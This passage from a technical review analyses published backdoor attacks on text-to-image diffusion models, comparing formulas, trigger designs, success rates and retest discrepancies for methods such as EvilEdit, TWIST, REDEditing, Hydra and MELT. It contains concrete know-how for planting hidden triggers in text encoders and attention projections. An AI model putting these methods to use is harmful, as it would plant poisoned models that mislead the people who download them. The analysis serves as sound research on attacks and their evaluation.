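To move the trigger while keeping the protected word fixed, the formula has to act on the feature that distinguishes them. A word on the far side of the trigger has more of that feature, so it overshoots. The target has the opposite feature, so it moves backwards, towards the trigger. Working in two dimensions exaggerates the effect because every vector lies in the same plane. CLIP's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and most words lie largely outside the plane that the trigger and a protected word define.

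Wang and colleagues tested the whitelist with "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a gun as the target. Without the whitelist, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a beautiful flower" could both produce the wrong picture, but both came out normally once it was added. They show sample images but give no false trigger rate. They also don't report results for near misses such as "black cat" or "beautiful kitten", which are a harder test than the protected words. In "black cat", the encoder gives "cat" a vector that isn't on the whitelist and may well be close to its vector in "beautiful cat".

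### What Wang and colleagues measured

The program applies the formula separately to every key and value projection in the U-Net, which together hold 2.2% of its weights. The edit takes about one second. The classifier detected a zebra in all 1,000 images that the edited Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated from "a photo of a beautiful cat". FID on clean prompts barely changed. LPIPS between images from the clean and edited models was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for Struppek and colleagues' retrained encoder in the same tests.

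In another example, "stop sign" produces a speed limit sign. This matters less for a person who asks for a picture than for a company that generates images of traffic signs to train a recognition system and doesn't look at each one.

One model can hold several of these backdoors. Wang and colleagues put five into v1.5 with a single edit. Each trigger was a meaningless pair of letters before an ordinary noun. For example, "cf cat" produced a banana and "tq dog" a zebra. The success rate was 99.5%. Images from clean prompts drifted further from the originals with each added backdoor, and Wang and colleagues warn that enough of them would make the model unusable.

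They also varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000. Smaller values changed the clean images more, and at 0.001 the model no longer worked properly. The success rate was much less sensitive to λ. The formula for a single pair does not predict this damage, because with one pair a smaller λ can at most move the trigger's projection all the way to its target. The whitelist is a more likely cause. When a protected word closely resembles the trigger, the formula has to magnify the small difference between them, and λ limits the magnification. If λ is too small, the projection of any other word that shares a little of that difference could change greatly.

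Some targets are hard to describe in words, so Wang and colleagues developed a variant that starts from an image. It uses textual inversion, a personalisation technique that keeps the model fixed and adjusts a text embedding until the model reproduces the image from it. This embedding replaces c_ta in the formula. Finding it took 301 seconds, and the edit was then as fast as before.

This variant also succeeded every time when the target was a photograph of a zebra. FID was 16.31, but LPIPS rose to 0.25. The classifier accepts any zebra, so the success rate doesn't measure how closely the generated zebras resembled the one in the photograph.

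### Three retests that disagree

Other groups have since run EvilEdit as a baseline for their own attacks and got very different success rates. Li and colleagues, who developed TWIST, got an average of 12.75%. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured 82% in *REDEditing*, with severe damage to clean images. Chen and colleagues again got 100% in their paper on SemBD.

| Test by | Trigger and target | Prompts | Model | Success | FID, clean to altered |
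|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "beautiful cat" to zebra | One template, 1,000 images | SD v1.5 | 100% | 16.16 to 16.29 |
| Chen and colleagues | Not listed for EvilEdit | Not listed for EvilEdit | SD v1.5 | 100% | 24.49 to 24.21 |
| Guo and colleagues | "cat" to zebra | 100 prompts, 10 images each | Probably SD v2.1-base | 82% | 19.47 to 45.48 |
| Li and colleagues | Four pairs of single words | 50 templates, 10 images each | SD v1.5 | 12.75% | 23.80 to 23.86 |

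The model version in the third row is inferred. Guo and colleagues do not name it next to their main results, but the figures for their own method in those results are identical to the ones they later give for v2.1-base.

The model version cannot account for the whole gap, since v1.5 produced both the highest and the lowest rates. Nor can the choice of target. Li and colleagues' four pairs included one with a zebra as the target, and "elephant" produced zebras in only 25.4% of images. "Cake" became pizza in 20.6%, "car" became a cow in 2.8% and "dog" became a cat in 2.2%. (Another of their tables gives 0% for the last pair.)

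Strict scoring is not the reason either, since the same classifier found the target in most images from TWIST on the same four pairs. EvilEdit's triggered images also had a low average CLIP score against the target text, 19.30, compared with 15.29 for the clean model and 24.60 for TWIST, so most of them had not changed into the target.

Varied prompts probably make the attack harder. EvilEdit computes its edit from the trigger alone, but the encoder gives a word a vector that also depends on the words before it, as with "dog" in "a tableau of dog", a prompt from Li and colleagues' templates. If this vector has a smaller dot product with c_tr, the word gets a smaller share of the step. TWIST reduces the problem by averaging the trigger over about ten contexts. Wang and colleagues measured their 100% on the single template "a photo of a", although they show sample images from longer prompts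 where the trigger also worked.

But Guo and colleagues reached 82% with varied prompts and single-word triggers, so something else must have weakened the attack in Li and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues also used a single word, "cat", in 80 different templates, with a gun as the target. When they plotted the values and images, the altered model's results for "cat" fell among those for guns.

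The most likely remaining cause is that the groups ran the edit differently. Wang and colleagues write the embedding as one vector, but the encoder produces 77, and they don't explain how their program pairs the two tokens of "beautiful cat" with the single token of "zebra". Because CLIP's text encoder doesn't let a token attend to later ones, "beautiful" has the same vector whether or not "cat" follows. If the edit includes that position, its objective is to move that vector to the target and also, because of the whitelist, to keep it where it is.

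The changes in FID fit this explanation. In Li and colleagues' retest, FID rose by only 0.06, less than half the rise that Wang and colleagues saw, as expected if the edit barely altered the model. In Guo and colleagues' retest, the edit seems instead to have been too strong. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their test of λ, with badly damaged clean images and a backdoor that still worked.

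However, the damage in Guo and colleagues' retest may be due more to their test than to EvilEdit, because every attack they tried did far more harm than it did in other groups' tests. For example, Struppek and colleagues' retraining raised FID by 10.64 in Guo and colleagues' retest, but by about 1 in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

Before generating more images, a researcher could narrow the question down by using the altered matrices to compute keys and values from the vectors at the trigger's position in each test prompt. If these are close to the target's and the picture still shows a dog, the problem lies further along in the U-Net. If they are not close, the edit failed to map the trigger to the target in that context.

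Until someone does this, the 100% figure is well supported only for "beautiful cat" and similar short prompts. The 78-percentage-point improvement that Li and colleagues claim for TWIST is no better supported, because they measure it against the lowest of the four results.

### Moving a concept's attributes along with its name

Guo and colleagues also object that EvilEdit redirects one noun without accounting for what the model associates with it. When "cat" produces a zebra, the rest of the scene for "A man feeds a cat" still suits a cat, and their sample images from EvilEdit contain implausible details. These details might make a user suspicious even if the classifier counts the attack as a success.

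REDEditing also redirects related attributes. The attacker asks the language model DeepSeek for matching facts about the trigger and the target, giving the example that cats like eating fish and zebras like eating grass. The program uses CLIP's text encoder to select the most closely related pairs, up to 20, and edits the projections so that each phrase about cats produces the keys and values of the corresponding phrase about zebras.

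Guo and colleagues also add a term to keep the target's own keys and values as they were. The two-dimensional example suggests why this might help, since there the target moved a long way when only the word related to the trigger had protection. Their full solution is

W = W°(c_b c_tᵀ + μ c_p c_pᵀ)(c_t c_tᵀ + c_p c_pᵀ)⁻¹

W° is the clean matrix, and c_t and c_b are the embeddings of the trigger and of the target with its attributes. The preserved embeddings, c_p, are in practice those of the target, and μ is a scaling factor meant to balance phrases of different lengths. Anyone who reproduces the method will probably have to add a term such as λI to the formula. Without it, the matrix on the right has an inverse only if the phrases supply at least as many independent vectors as the embedding has dimensions, and twenty short pairs are unlikely to supply that many.

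A last step adds a small multiple of the trigger embeddings' main directions to the weights, in order to push the trigger further from its old meaning. Guo and colleagues present it as the solution to a maximisation problem, but the printed objective has no upper limit, so the step is better understood as a rule of thumb that they tested. They added the parts one at a time, starting from EvilEdit:

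| Version | Success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 82.0% | 45.48 |
| With related attributes and a protected target | 86.6% | 33.29 |
| With scaling as well | 88.1% | 30.77 |
| With the last step as well (REDEditing) | 91.3% | 25.34 |

Most of the improvement in FID came with the attributes and the protected target. Guo and colleagues did not test these two separately, so protecting the target may account for much of the improvement. They also write that REDEditing's FID is within 1.3% of the clean model's, but in their table it rises by 30%, from 19.47 to 25.34.

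It is harder to judge whether the scenes look more natural, because the evidence is a handful of sample images, and the classifier that produced the success rates only detects whether an image contains a zebra. The CLIP score against the target prompt rose from 23.02 to 29.62, which is some support, because the prompt describes the whole scene.

### Keys, values and the number of layers

Guo and colleagues also restricted REDEditing to some of the matrices, to find out which ones the attack needs:

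| Matrices edited | Success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values in all layers | 91.3% | 25.34 |
| Values only, all layers | 85.9% | 49.54 |
| Keys only, all layers | 78.4% | 62.12 |
| Keys and values, last layer only | 32.2% | 104.97 |
| Keys and values, first layer only | 24.6% | 136.75 |

One layer is not enough because each cross-attention layer receives the prompt's embedding directly from the text encoder. If only the first layer turns the cat into a zebra, the other fifteen still supply the keys and values of a cat. The text encoder is different, since later layers there build on the output of earlier ones. This is why TWIST can work with a single matrix while EvilEdit changes all 32 projections. (Guo and colleagues refer to 32 cross-attention layers, but they are presumably counting the key and value matrices separately.)

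The results for keys and values only partly fit the rule of thumb that keys control placement and values control appearance. Editing only the values works better than editing only the keys, as the rule predicts. But when only the keys were edited, 78.4% of the images still showed a zebra, even though the image regions that attend to "cat" should still receive the value for a cat. Guo and colleagues don't explain this result. Either keys influence content more than the rule allows, or some feature of this test favours zebras.

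Editing one layer gave an FID about five times as high as editing all of them, even though it makes only a small part of the same changes and should harm clean images less. Guo and colleagues suggest that the unedited layers mix clean and altered information and produce meaningless pictures. That could happen with triggered prompts, but it doesn't explain worse images from prompts without the trigger, which they say they used for FID. The success rates are therefore a better guide here than the FID scores.

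### Training the same matrices on pictures

A formula that works with text embeddings can make the model draw a teddy bear, but not a particular one. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) gets closer to producing a particular object by training the key and value projections on pictures. Its first attack, AttnBackdoor, pairs a few photographs of one object with a triggered caption such as "a photo of [V] apple", where [V] stands for a special token. The attack then runs 300 steps of ordinary diffusion training, updating only W_k and W_v.

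Training brings back the false triggers that EvilEdit's whitelist is meant to prevent. Every triggered caption contains "apple", so the model can learn to connect the target with that word instead of with [V]. In one test, 85.3% of images showed the target when they should not have. When half of each batch was ordinary pictures of apples with ordinary captions, generated by the clean model, the false trigger rate fell to 11.2%, and the success rate fell only from 94.2% to 91.0%. An error in roughly one image out of nine would still be conspicuous for a word as common as "apple".

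In the main comparison, with a teddy bear as the target, AttnBackdoor succeeded in 97.2% of images. The sample images match the shape and colour of the photographed object more closely than those of earlier personalisation attacks. The paper reports no measurement of this resemblance, because the success rate again comes from a classifier that recognises a category.

AttnBackdoor's success rate stayed between 84% and 90% whether the trigger was "beautiful cat", "[v]cat", the meaningless string "cfzxc" or the misspelling "cta". The misspelling is an unusual choice because users would occasionally type it by mistake. A person who got a strange picture would probably correct the typo and see the problem disappear.

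The paper's other attack, SemBackdoor, makes a rank-one edit to the text encoder. It closely resembles TWIST but includes the matrix C⁻¹, which TWIST omits. The program estimates this matrix from 100,000 Wikipedia texts. SemBackdoor succeeded in 98.6% of images and disturbed clean ones less than AttnBackdoor did, with an LPIPS of 0.11 against 0.25 and an FID of 28.64 against 38.48. This is probably because AttnBackdoor has to fit the projections to specific photographs, while SemBackdoor only redirects one text to another.

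SemBackdoor's success rate was close to 98% when it edited layers 0 to 5 and dropped sharply for layers 9 to 11. This pattern matches neither TWIST's results nor ReFACT's. The paper attributes its result to later layers reusing what earlier ones produce. Three similar edits to CLIP encoders have given three different patterns, so the best layer to edit seems to depend at least as much on the details of the method as on the encoder.

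### Hundreds of concepts in one model

People who share image models often build on each other's versions, so several attackers could alter the same model one after another without knowing about each other. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with eight attackers. Each received the model from the previous attacker and added its own share of a list of concept pairs, using a trigger word together with an ordinary noun. In one example, combining the trigger with "sunglass" makes the model produce a sandwich.

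EvilEdit did badly under these conditions on Stable Diffusion v1.5:

| Concept pairs in total | Success | Clean prompts drawn correctly | FID (clean model: 18.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.3% | 60.1% | 40.1 |
| 150 | 56.3% | 40.8% | 63.9 |
| 250 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 78.6 |
| 500 | 25.8% | 22.4% | 80.9 |

These figures need some caution because *Awakening the Hydra* probably repeats the results of one EvilEdit test for all three of its sets of test prompts. EvilEdit's results are identical across the sets, down to the second decimal of FID, while the other attacks' results differ.

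The decline itself is plausible. With 50 pairs, each attacker adds only six or seven, about as many as the five that worked almost perfectly in EvilEdit's original tests. But EvilEdit added those five in a single calculation that took all of them into account. Here each attacker's formula protects the words in its own triggers but not the triggers of earlier attackers, and every new edit changes the earlier triggers' keys and values by an amount that depends on the dot product. Each attacker also starts from projections that the previous ones have distorted, so even the target's key and value may no longer be right.

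The paper's own attack, Hydra, trains the text encoder and the U-Net instead of using the formula. It first chooses the triggers with a genetic algorithm, which searches a list of rare words by repeatedly recombining and mutating the best candidates. A candidate scores higher for moving the noun's embedding towards the target, and lower for changing the prompt's meaning too much or disturbing other concepts.

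Training then has two stages. In the first, a temporary classifier predicts from the text embedding which of the backdoors, if any, a prompt contains. This pushes the encoder to keep their embeddings distinct. In the second, the encoder and the U-Net train together on clean and triggered examples. Some examples add a trigger to an unrelated prompt and leave the picture unchanged, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger when its noun is absent.

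With 500 concept pairs and eight attackers, Hydra succeeded in 97.5% of images according to human judges and 95.1% according to CLIP. FID rose from 18.7 to 20.1. The human-judged rate comes from a sample of 100 images, each judged by one person, so it can't cover most of the 500 pairs. The CLIP rate covers more images but relies on a similarity threshold.

The choice of trigger mattered mainly for clean images. With 50 pairs and the same two-stage training, replacing the optimised triggers with random ones lowered the success rate from 98.8% to 92.5%, but the share of clean prompts drawn correctly fell from 98.3% to 45.3%. EvilEdit's formula suggests a similar effect, because a trigger whose vector has little in common with those of other words disturbs them less. Nobody seems to have tried optimising triggers this way with EvilEdit.

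Hydra worked best with the trigger directly before the noun, and its success rate fell to 88.7% with the trigger at the end of the prompt. CLIP's one-way attention may partly explain the drop, since a trigger at the end can't change the noun's own vector. But a trigger directly after the noun can't change that vector either, and it still succeeded 97.8% of the time, so one-way attention isn't the whole explanation.

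In a further test, the attackers used different methods. Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2% when it was applied first and followed by five other attacks, including EvilEdit. When Hydra was applied last, its success rate was 97.9%.

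## Newer image models with several or larger text encoders

In Stable Diffusion v1.5, every cross-attention layer uses the output of a single CLIP encoder. Newer models have larger encoders, several encoders or a different kind of attention, and each could affect whether a backdoor still works.

### From one CLIP encoder to language models

Stable Diffusion 2.1 still has a single text encoder, a larger version of CLIP. SDXL uses both CLIP-L, the encoder from v1.5, and the larger CLIP-G. It joins their outputs end to end, so the U-Net receives 2,048 numbers for each token, 768 from CLIP-L and 1,280 from CLIP-G.

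Stable Diffusion 3 keeps both CLIP encoders and adds T5-XXL, which Google trained on text alone. T5 has about 85% of the three encoders' 5.58 billion weights. Its vectors follow the CLIP vectors in one sequence, so a patch of the image can attend to CLIP's vectors for a word, T5's or both. T5 also lacks CLIP's one-way mask, so a trigger at the end of a prompt can change the vectors of all the words before it.

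FLUX.1 also uses T5 and CLIP-L, but CLIP-L supplies only one summary vector for the whole prompt, and all the vectors for individual tokens come from T5.

More recent open-weight models use general language models as text encoders. HiDream-I1 has four encoders, one of them Llama 3.1. Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from the language model Qwen. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) describes this use of Qwen as part of a trend towards supplementing or replacing the older encoders.

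| Model | Text encoders | How the image takes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | CLIP-L | Cross-attention |
| SD v2.1 | CLIP-H | Cross-attention |
| SDXL | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | Cross-attention |
| SD 3 and 3.5 | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL | Joint attention |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP-L (summary only), T5-XXL | Joint attention |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen | Joint attention |

### Text and image in the same attention layer

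SD 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which handles text tokens and patches of the image together. *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) gives the formula for this joint attention:

softmax([Q_t ; Q_i][K_t ; K_i]ᵀ/√d)[V_t ; V_i]

The subscripts stand for text and image, and the semicolon means that one list follows the other. The text still has its own key and value projections, but it now has queries too, so text tokens take in information from the image and image tokens take in information from the text. *DCEdit* (2025) divides the resulting attention map into four parts: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. The part in which the image attends to the text serves the same function as the old cross-attention layers.

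Earlier models kept the text vectors fixed, but SD 3.5 and FLUX update them at every layer, as Kumar, Joly and colleagues explain in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). After a few layers, the vector for "cat" therefore depends on the half-finished picture as well as the prompt. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an editing model from the same family as Qwen-Image, has 60 such layers, according to *AttnRouter* (2026).

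Attacks on the text encoder don't depend on this difference, because they change the vectors before the generator receives them, but EvilEdit's formula assumes that every layer reads the encoder's original output. *ConsistEdit* (2025) reports that U-Net techniques that edit pictures by controlling attention have already become ineffective because of the same difference.

### Which encoders an attacker has to alter

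In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues tested how many of SD 3's three text encoders an attacker has to alter. They retrained each encoder separately with Struppek and colleagues' two losses, then generated images with all seven combinations that included at least one altered encoder. The trigger was again a Cyrillic о, which they put in a random word of the caption for whole-prompt and style backdoors and in the word "dog" for object backdoors. They also tried actions as a fourth kind of target. With the trigger in "pointing", a boy would hold, touch or kiss a dog instead of pointing at it.

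The smallest set of encoders that worked as well as all three depended on the target:

| Target | Encoders altered | Success, full retraining | Success, low-rank training | Weights trained in the low-rank version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5 | 97.8% | 99% | 11.40 million |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.32 million |
| Style | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.06 million |
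| Action | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.06 million |

Altering any single encoder was not enough to replace the whole prompt. Altering both CLIP encoders replaced it in 70% of images, and altering T5 as well raised this to 98%. The whole-prompt and style tests used only 50 captions, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

Altering T5 as well left the rate for actions at 76%. Chen and colleagues suggest that an interaction between two figures depends partly on the image generator. They do not report how often the clean model draws the action when the prompt asks for it directly, so 76% may be close to the generator's limit.

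The low-rank version, MELT, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to the attention and feed-forward layers. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, like TWIST's rank-one edit but of higher rank. Chen and colleagues report training less than 0.2% of the total weights, although the whole-prompt attack trains slightly more. That total includes all three encoders, even when the attack doesn't change all of them. The object backdoor trains 6.32 million weights, which is still only 0.9% of CLIP-G. FID was between 24.29 and 25.01 for the low-rank attacks, against 24.46 for the clean model.

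*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also applies the retraining attack to SD 3.5, but to test detectors rather than to find out which encoders matter.

### What a success rate of zero means

Li and colleagues, who developed TWIST, compared four attacks on three Stable Diffusion models, using "dog" as the trigger and "cat" as the target. Chen and colleagues ran three of those attacks on two of those models, with one object as the target. Both tests included a personalisation attack, which uses a few pictures to teach the model the wrong subject for a word.

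| Attack | SD v1.5, Li | SD v1.5, Chen | SD v2.1, Li | SDXL, Li | SDXL, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the encoder | 91% | 99% | 0% | 79% | 98% |
| EvilEdit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 46% |
| Personalisation | 100% | 92% | 96% | 50% | 6% |
| TWIST | 100% | not tested | 98% | 98% | not tested |
| MELT | not tested | 100% | not tested | not tested | 100% |

A zero could mean that the model resists the attack or that the testers adapted the attack badly. EvilEdit's zero on v1.5 can't be due to the model, because both Chen and colleagues and EvilEdit's developers got 100% on it. Since EvilEdit failed on a model where it is known to work, its zero on v2.1 is not evidence that v2.1 resists it.

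Retraining also scored zero on v2.1, but TWIST turned dogs into cats in 98% of images on the same model, so the generator can draw the cat when it receives suitable vectors. Li and colleagues report a combined CLIP score, which adds the match between triggered images and the target to the match between clean images and their prompts. This score fell from 31.71 to 28.29 with retraining. If retraining had barely changed the encoder, the score should have stayed about the same. It seems more likely that retraining moved the embeddings to the wrong place, perhaps because the settings suited the smaller encoder of v1.5.

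An attack could also train the wrong vectors. SDXL takes its token vectors from the second-to-last layer of each encoder, so an attack that matched only the final layer's output would target vectors that the U-Net doesn't receive. Li and colleagues don't describe how they adapted the retraining attack, so this is only a guess at what explains their 79% on SDXL.

In their SDXL tests, the unaltered model had an FID of 83.11, compared with 18.65 in Chen and colleagues' tests. FID can differ between papers, but a gap this large suggests that something was wrong with the images before any attack, perhaps because they were generated at a size that SDXL handles badly.

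EvilEdit also did worse on SDXL than on v1.5 in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the drop to 46% might reflect a real difficulty. But SemBD reached nearly 100% by training the same key and value projections in SDXL, so the drop doesn't show that these matrices are hard to backdoor. The edit may also have missed part of the model. Chen and colleagues list 19.3 million edited weights for both models, but the key and value projections in SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers hold about 341 million. If the figure is correct, the edit reached only 6% of the weights it should have changed. They probably copied it from v1.5, because they also list 860 million weights for the personalisation attack on SDXL, which is the size of v1.5's U-Net.

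TWIST's results are more consistent. On FLUX.1, Li and colleagues edited only T5 and still turned dogs into cats in 95% of images. The edit harmed image quality more than on v1.5, raising FID by 3.27 compared with 0.64. They also attacked CLIP-L using a target embedding from a clean CLIP-H, with a small trained layer to convert between the two vector sizes. This attack succeeded in 98% of images.

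The results on larger encoders also weaken the claim that the seventh layer is a bottleneck. Li and colleagues state that they edited layer 7 in every experiment except the one that compared layers. Layer 7 is just past the middle of CLIP-L's twelve layers, but less than a third of the way through T5's 24. If text and images came into alignment at a single layer, that layer would be unlikely to have the same number in encoders of such different depths, especially since T5 was never trained on images.

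### When clean encoders can outvote an altered one

If an attacker alters one of a model's text encoders, the others still encode the user's prompt. This protects the model only if the clean encoders influence the image enough to outweigh the altered one.

On SD 3, a clean T5 encoder gave some protection against the whole-prompt attack, which failed in 30% of images when only the two CLIP encoders were altered. Only one word in the caption contains the Cyrillic letter, so T5 can still pass on most of the scene as the user described it.

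Objects had no such protection. Altering CLIP-G alone changed the dog into the target in every image, even though the other two encoders were clean. This may be partly because SD 3's developers randomly left out individual encoders during training, so that people could run the model without T5 to save memory. A generator trained this way learns to use whichever encoders are present, and its training doesn't reward checking one against another.

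The test may also have made it too easy for the altered encoder to override the clean ones. The trigger was a Cyrillic letter inside the word "dog", and the clean encoders may not have fully recognised the misspelt word. A fairer test would leave "dog" intact and put the trigger elsewhere in the prompt. The FLUX.1 result partly fills this gap, because its trigger was the ordinary word "dog", which the clean CLIP-L encoder encoded correctly. The altered T5 encoder still overrode CLIP-L in 95% of images, presumably because T5 supplies the vectors for each token while CLIP-L supplies only a summary, so the influence of each encoder matters more than the number of encoders.

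Redundancy also depends on the attacker being able to reach only some of the encoders. That may be true if a user assembles a model from separate sources. But someone who republishes a whole model controls every encoder in it, and MELT altered all three of SD 3's with 11.4 million trained weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) similarly leaves no clean encoder, but it changes the source files that run the encoders instead of the weights, covering both CLIP and T5 in SD 3.5 and FLUX.1.

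A model such as Qwen-Image relies on one language model to encode text, so, as in v1.5, there is no second encoder to limit the damage. The editing technique behind TWIST was first developed for language models and may well transfer. However, the published tests of prompt-word backdoors appear to cover only models with CLIP or T5 encoders, so any success rate for Qwen-Image would be speculation.

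### A closed-form edit for joint attention

Nobody appears to have shown a backdoor computed by formula, like EvilEdit's, in a model with joint attention. The formula requires the trigger's vector at each layer it edits. In a U-Net, this vector is always the encoder's output. In a diffusion transformer, the vector is known in advance only at the first layer, and after that it varies with the picture, the noise and the rest of the prompt.

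Work on removing concepts suggests this may not be a complete obstacle. Kumar and colleagues applied UCE, which uses a similar formula, to the key and value projections of SD 3.5 and FLUX.1 to erase objects. After the edit, 84% of SD 3.5's images and 87% of FLUX.1's no longer showed the erased object, whereas the unedited models drew the requested object about 95% of the time. The edit also made both models worse at drawing other objects, which appeared correctly in only 82% of each model's images.

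UCE's effect on styles is much less clear. It seems to have removed them from 67% of FLUX.1's images, but the classifier recognised the requested style in only 32% of images from the unedited model, so about 68% would have counted as successful removals without any edit.

Restricting the edit to a few layers made it much weaker. When Kumar and colleagues limited the LOCOEDIT method to the three most influential layers, it removed objects from only 38% of SD 3.5's images and 36% of FLUX.1's. Guo and colleagues similarly found that editing a single cross-attention layer of a U-Net is not enough.

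Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, avoided the attention layers when they worked on FLUX.1. They edited the embedding layers of the text encoders, which look up a vector for each token before the encoder mixes the words. Their formula amounts to

W\* = W + W(c\* − c)vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where c is the vector of the concept to erase, c\* is a harmless replacement, and v is the part of c at right angles to every vector on a list of protected concepts. The edit has no effect on the protected vectors, whereas EvilEdit's whitelist only penalises changes to them. On average, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 1.0% of images, compared with 23.9% for UCE in the same position and 90.6% before any edit.

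The algebra would be the same if c\* stood for a zebra, so a method for erasing concepts could in principle redirect them. But a backdoor is harder to achieve than a removal, because it has to produce the attacker's target without changing the results of clean prompts, while a removal succeeds with any picture that has no cat. An edit to the embedding layers also affects every "cat", not just the one in "beautiful cat", because the encoder hasn't yet combined the words at that point.

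An edit to the attention projections is incomplete for a different reason. SD 3.5 and FLUX.1 also use a summary of the prompt to adjust the whole network, and this summary doesn't pass through the key and value projections. Kumar and colleagues found that their removal method suppressed concepts effectively only when it also changed this second route. After an edit to the projections alone, the summary would still represent a cat while the edited keys and values represented a zebra.

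## Why this route is cheap to attack and hard to watch

Wang and colleagues, like most researchers who publish these attacks, argue that tampering with the conditioning pathway takes few resources and leaves few visible signs. Both claims have good evidence for older versions of Stable Diffusion. But attacks on other parts of the model can also require few resources and be hard to spot, and a retrained text encoder can degrade images from clean prompts more than the usual tests show.

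### Why so little work is enough

An attacker pays for computing time and data, so the number of weights changed is a poor measure of an attack's cost, though the usual argument that these attacks are cheap starts with that number. EvilEdit rewrites 2.2% of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion v1.5, and TWIST changes a single matrix in the text encoder. But once a program has the new values, it can overwrite 860 million weights almost as easily as 19 million. The number also grows with the model. SDXL's key and value projections hold about 341 million weights, nearly three times as many as the whole text encoder of v1.5.

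A more important saving is that the target usually has an embedding already, so the attacker needs no pictures of it.

Redirecting the text seems to help even when the attacker has pictures. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in LoRAs, small files of additional weights that teach a model a new subject or style. In their example, the LoRA makes "car" produce a Lamborghini and "cool car" produce a cat. When they trained an ordinary LoRA on a mixture of correct and poisoned pictures, the backdoor worked in only 5.4% of images on v1.5. The two prompts have similar embeddings, and training kept pulling them towards different pictures.

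They then added a loss that acts on the embeddings directly:

(1 − s_target)² + (1 + s_ordinary)²

Here s_target is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the trigger and the target, and s_ordinary is the same for the trigger and the ordinary word. The loss is smallest when the trigger's embedding points in the same direction as that of "cat" and in the opposite direction to that of "car". With this loss, the success rate rose to 99.8%. On SDXL, it rose from 4.9% to 99.6%. Other changes may explain part of the improvement, because the new version also gave the poisoned pictures more weight in the early denoising steps and had almost twice as many trainable weights on v1.5.

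This shortcut doesn't help when the target is hard to describe in words. If the target is a photograph, EvilEdit first takes 301 seconds to find a matching embedding.

The key and value projections are also linear, so EvilEdit can compute its edit with a formula in a second. An attack can be fast without linearity, since TWIST needs only 25 seconds to search for a suitable change even though the text encoder as a whole is not linear. Using a formula doesn't guarantee success. In the retests described earlier, EvilEdit's success rate ranged from 12.75% to 100%. Lyu and colleagues got 98.3%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the images.

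The remaining saving is that the backdoor rarely has to survive further training, because most applications use the text encoder unchanged. Li and colleagues, who developed TWIST, make this assumption but also tested what happens when a user adds a LoRA. They downloaded ten LoRAs from Civitai and combined each with an encoder in which "dog" produced a cat:

| LoRAs added by the user | TWIST, average success | Retrained encoder, average success |
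|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated to dogs | 88% | 81% |
| Five for dogs | 64% | 50% |

The individual dog LoRAs varied widely around their averages. One disabled both backdoors completely, and another reduced the success rate to 41% for TWIST and 4% for the retrained encoder. The other three had much less effect. A user who customises the model for the same subject as the trigger may disable the backdoor without knowing it was there, but most other customisation leaves it working.

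Ordinary fine-tuning didn't reliably remove EvilEdit's backdoor either. Wang and colleagues trained an altered model for another 1,500 steps on captioned Pokémon pictures. In one part of their paper they report that the backdoor still worked up to 80% of the time, and in another, up to 90%.

### What each attack costs

Wang and colleagues also compared the resources needed for four attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The personalisation attack uses DreamBooth. The clean model's FID was 16.16.

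| Attack | Time | Data listed | Success | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I (retrains the U-Net) | 43,962 seconds | 500 captioned images | 47.5% | 16.52 | 0.22 |
| Personalisation | 144 seconds | 6 images | 69.8% | 21.06 | 0.51 |
| Retraining the text encoder | 64 seconds | 635,561 captions | 98.4% | 17.11 | 0.20 |
| EvilEdit | 1 second | None | 100% | 16.29 | 0.16 |

The data column makes retraining the encoder look more demanding than it is, since the standard attack uses only 16,000 of the 635,561 captions.

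The one-second figure comes from an A800, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, although the paper describes the attack as running on a consumer GPU. The consumer GPU claim is still plausible, because the main calculation is inverting a 768 by 768 matrix, which any modern computer can do quickly.

However, the other routes in the table also take little computing. Personalisation takes less than two and a half minutes and six pictures, and Li and colleagues ran it in 118 seconds with five. An attacker who can run a one-second attack can also run a two-minute one. Even BadT2I's 12 hours on one GPU is very little compared with the roughly 150,000 GPU hours used to train Stable Diffusion v1.5.

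The stronger argument for the text route is that it gives better results with so few resources. In Wang and colleagues' tests, personalisation succeeded less often than EvilEdit and did much more damage to clean images. The size of that damage is uncertain, because when Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the two methods had nearly the same LPIPS (0.143 for personalisation and 0.135 for EvilEdit). EvilEdit still had a clearly better FID, at 16.31 against 28.46, and Li and colleagues also found that personalisation raised FID far more than the other attacks did. Personalisation therefore probably does reduce image quality more, even if its effect on individual images varies between tests.

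None of these times include the rest of the attacker's work. Generating 1,000 images to check the backdoor almost certainly took longer than EvilEdit's edit, and persuading people to download the model could take weeks, so the difference between one second and two minutes is unimportant.

### Attacking the tokenizer, the encoder or the generator

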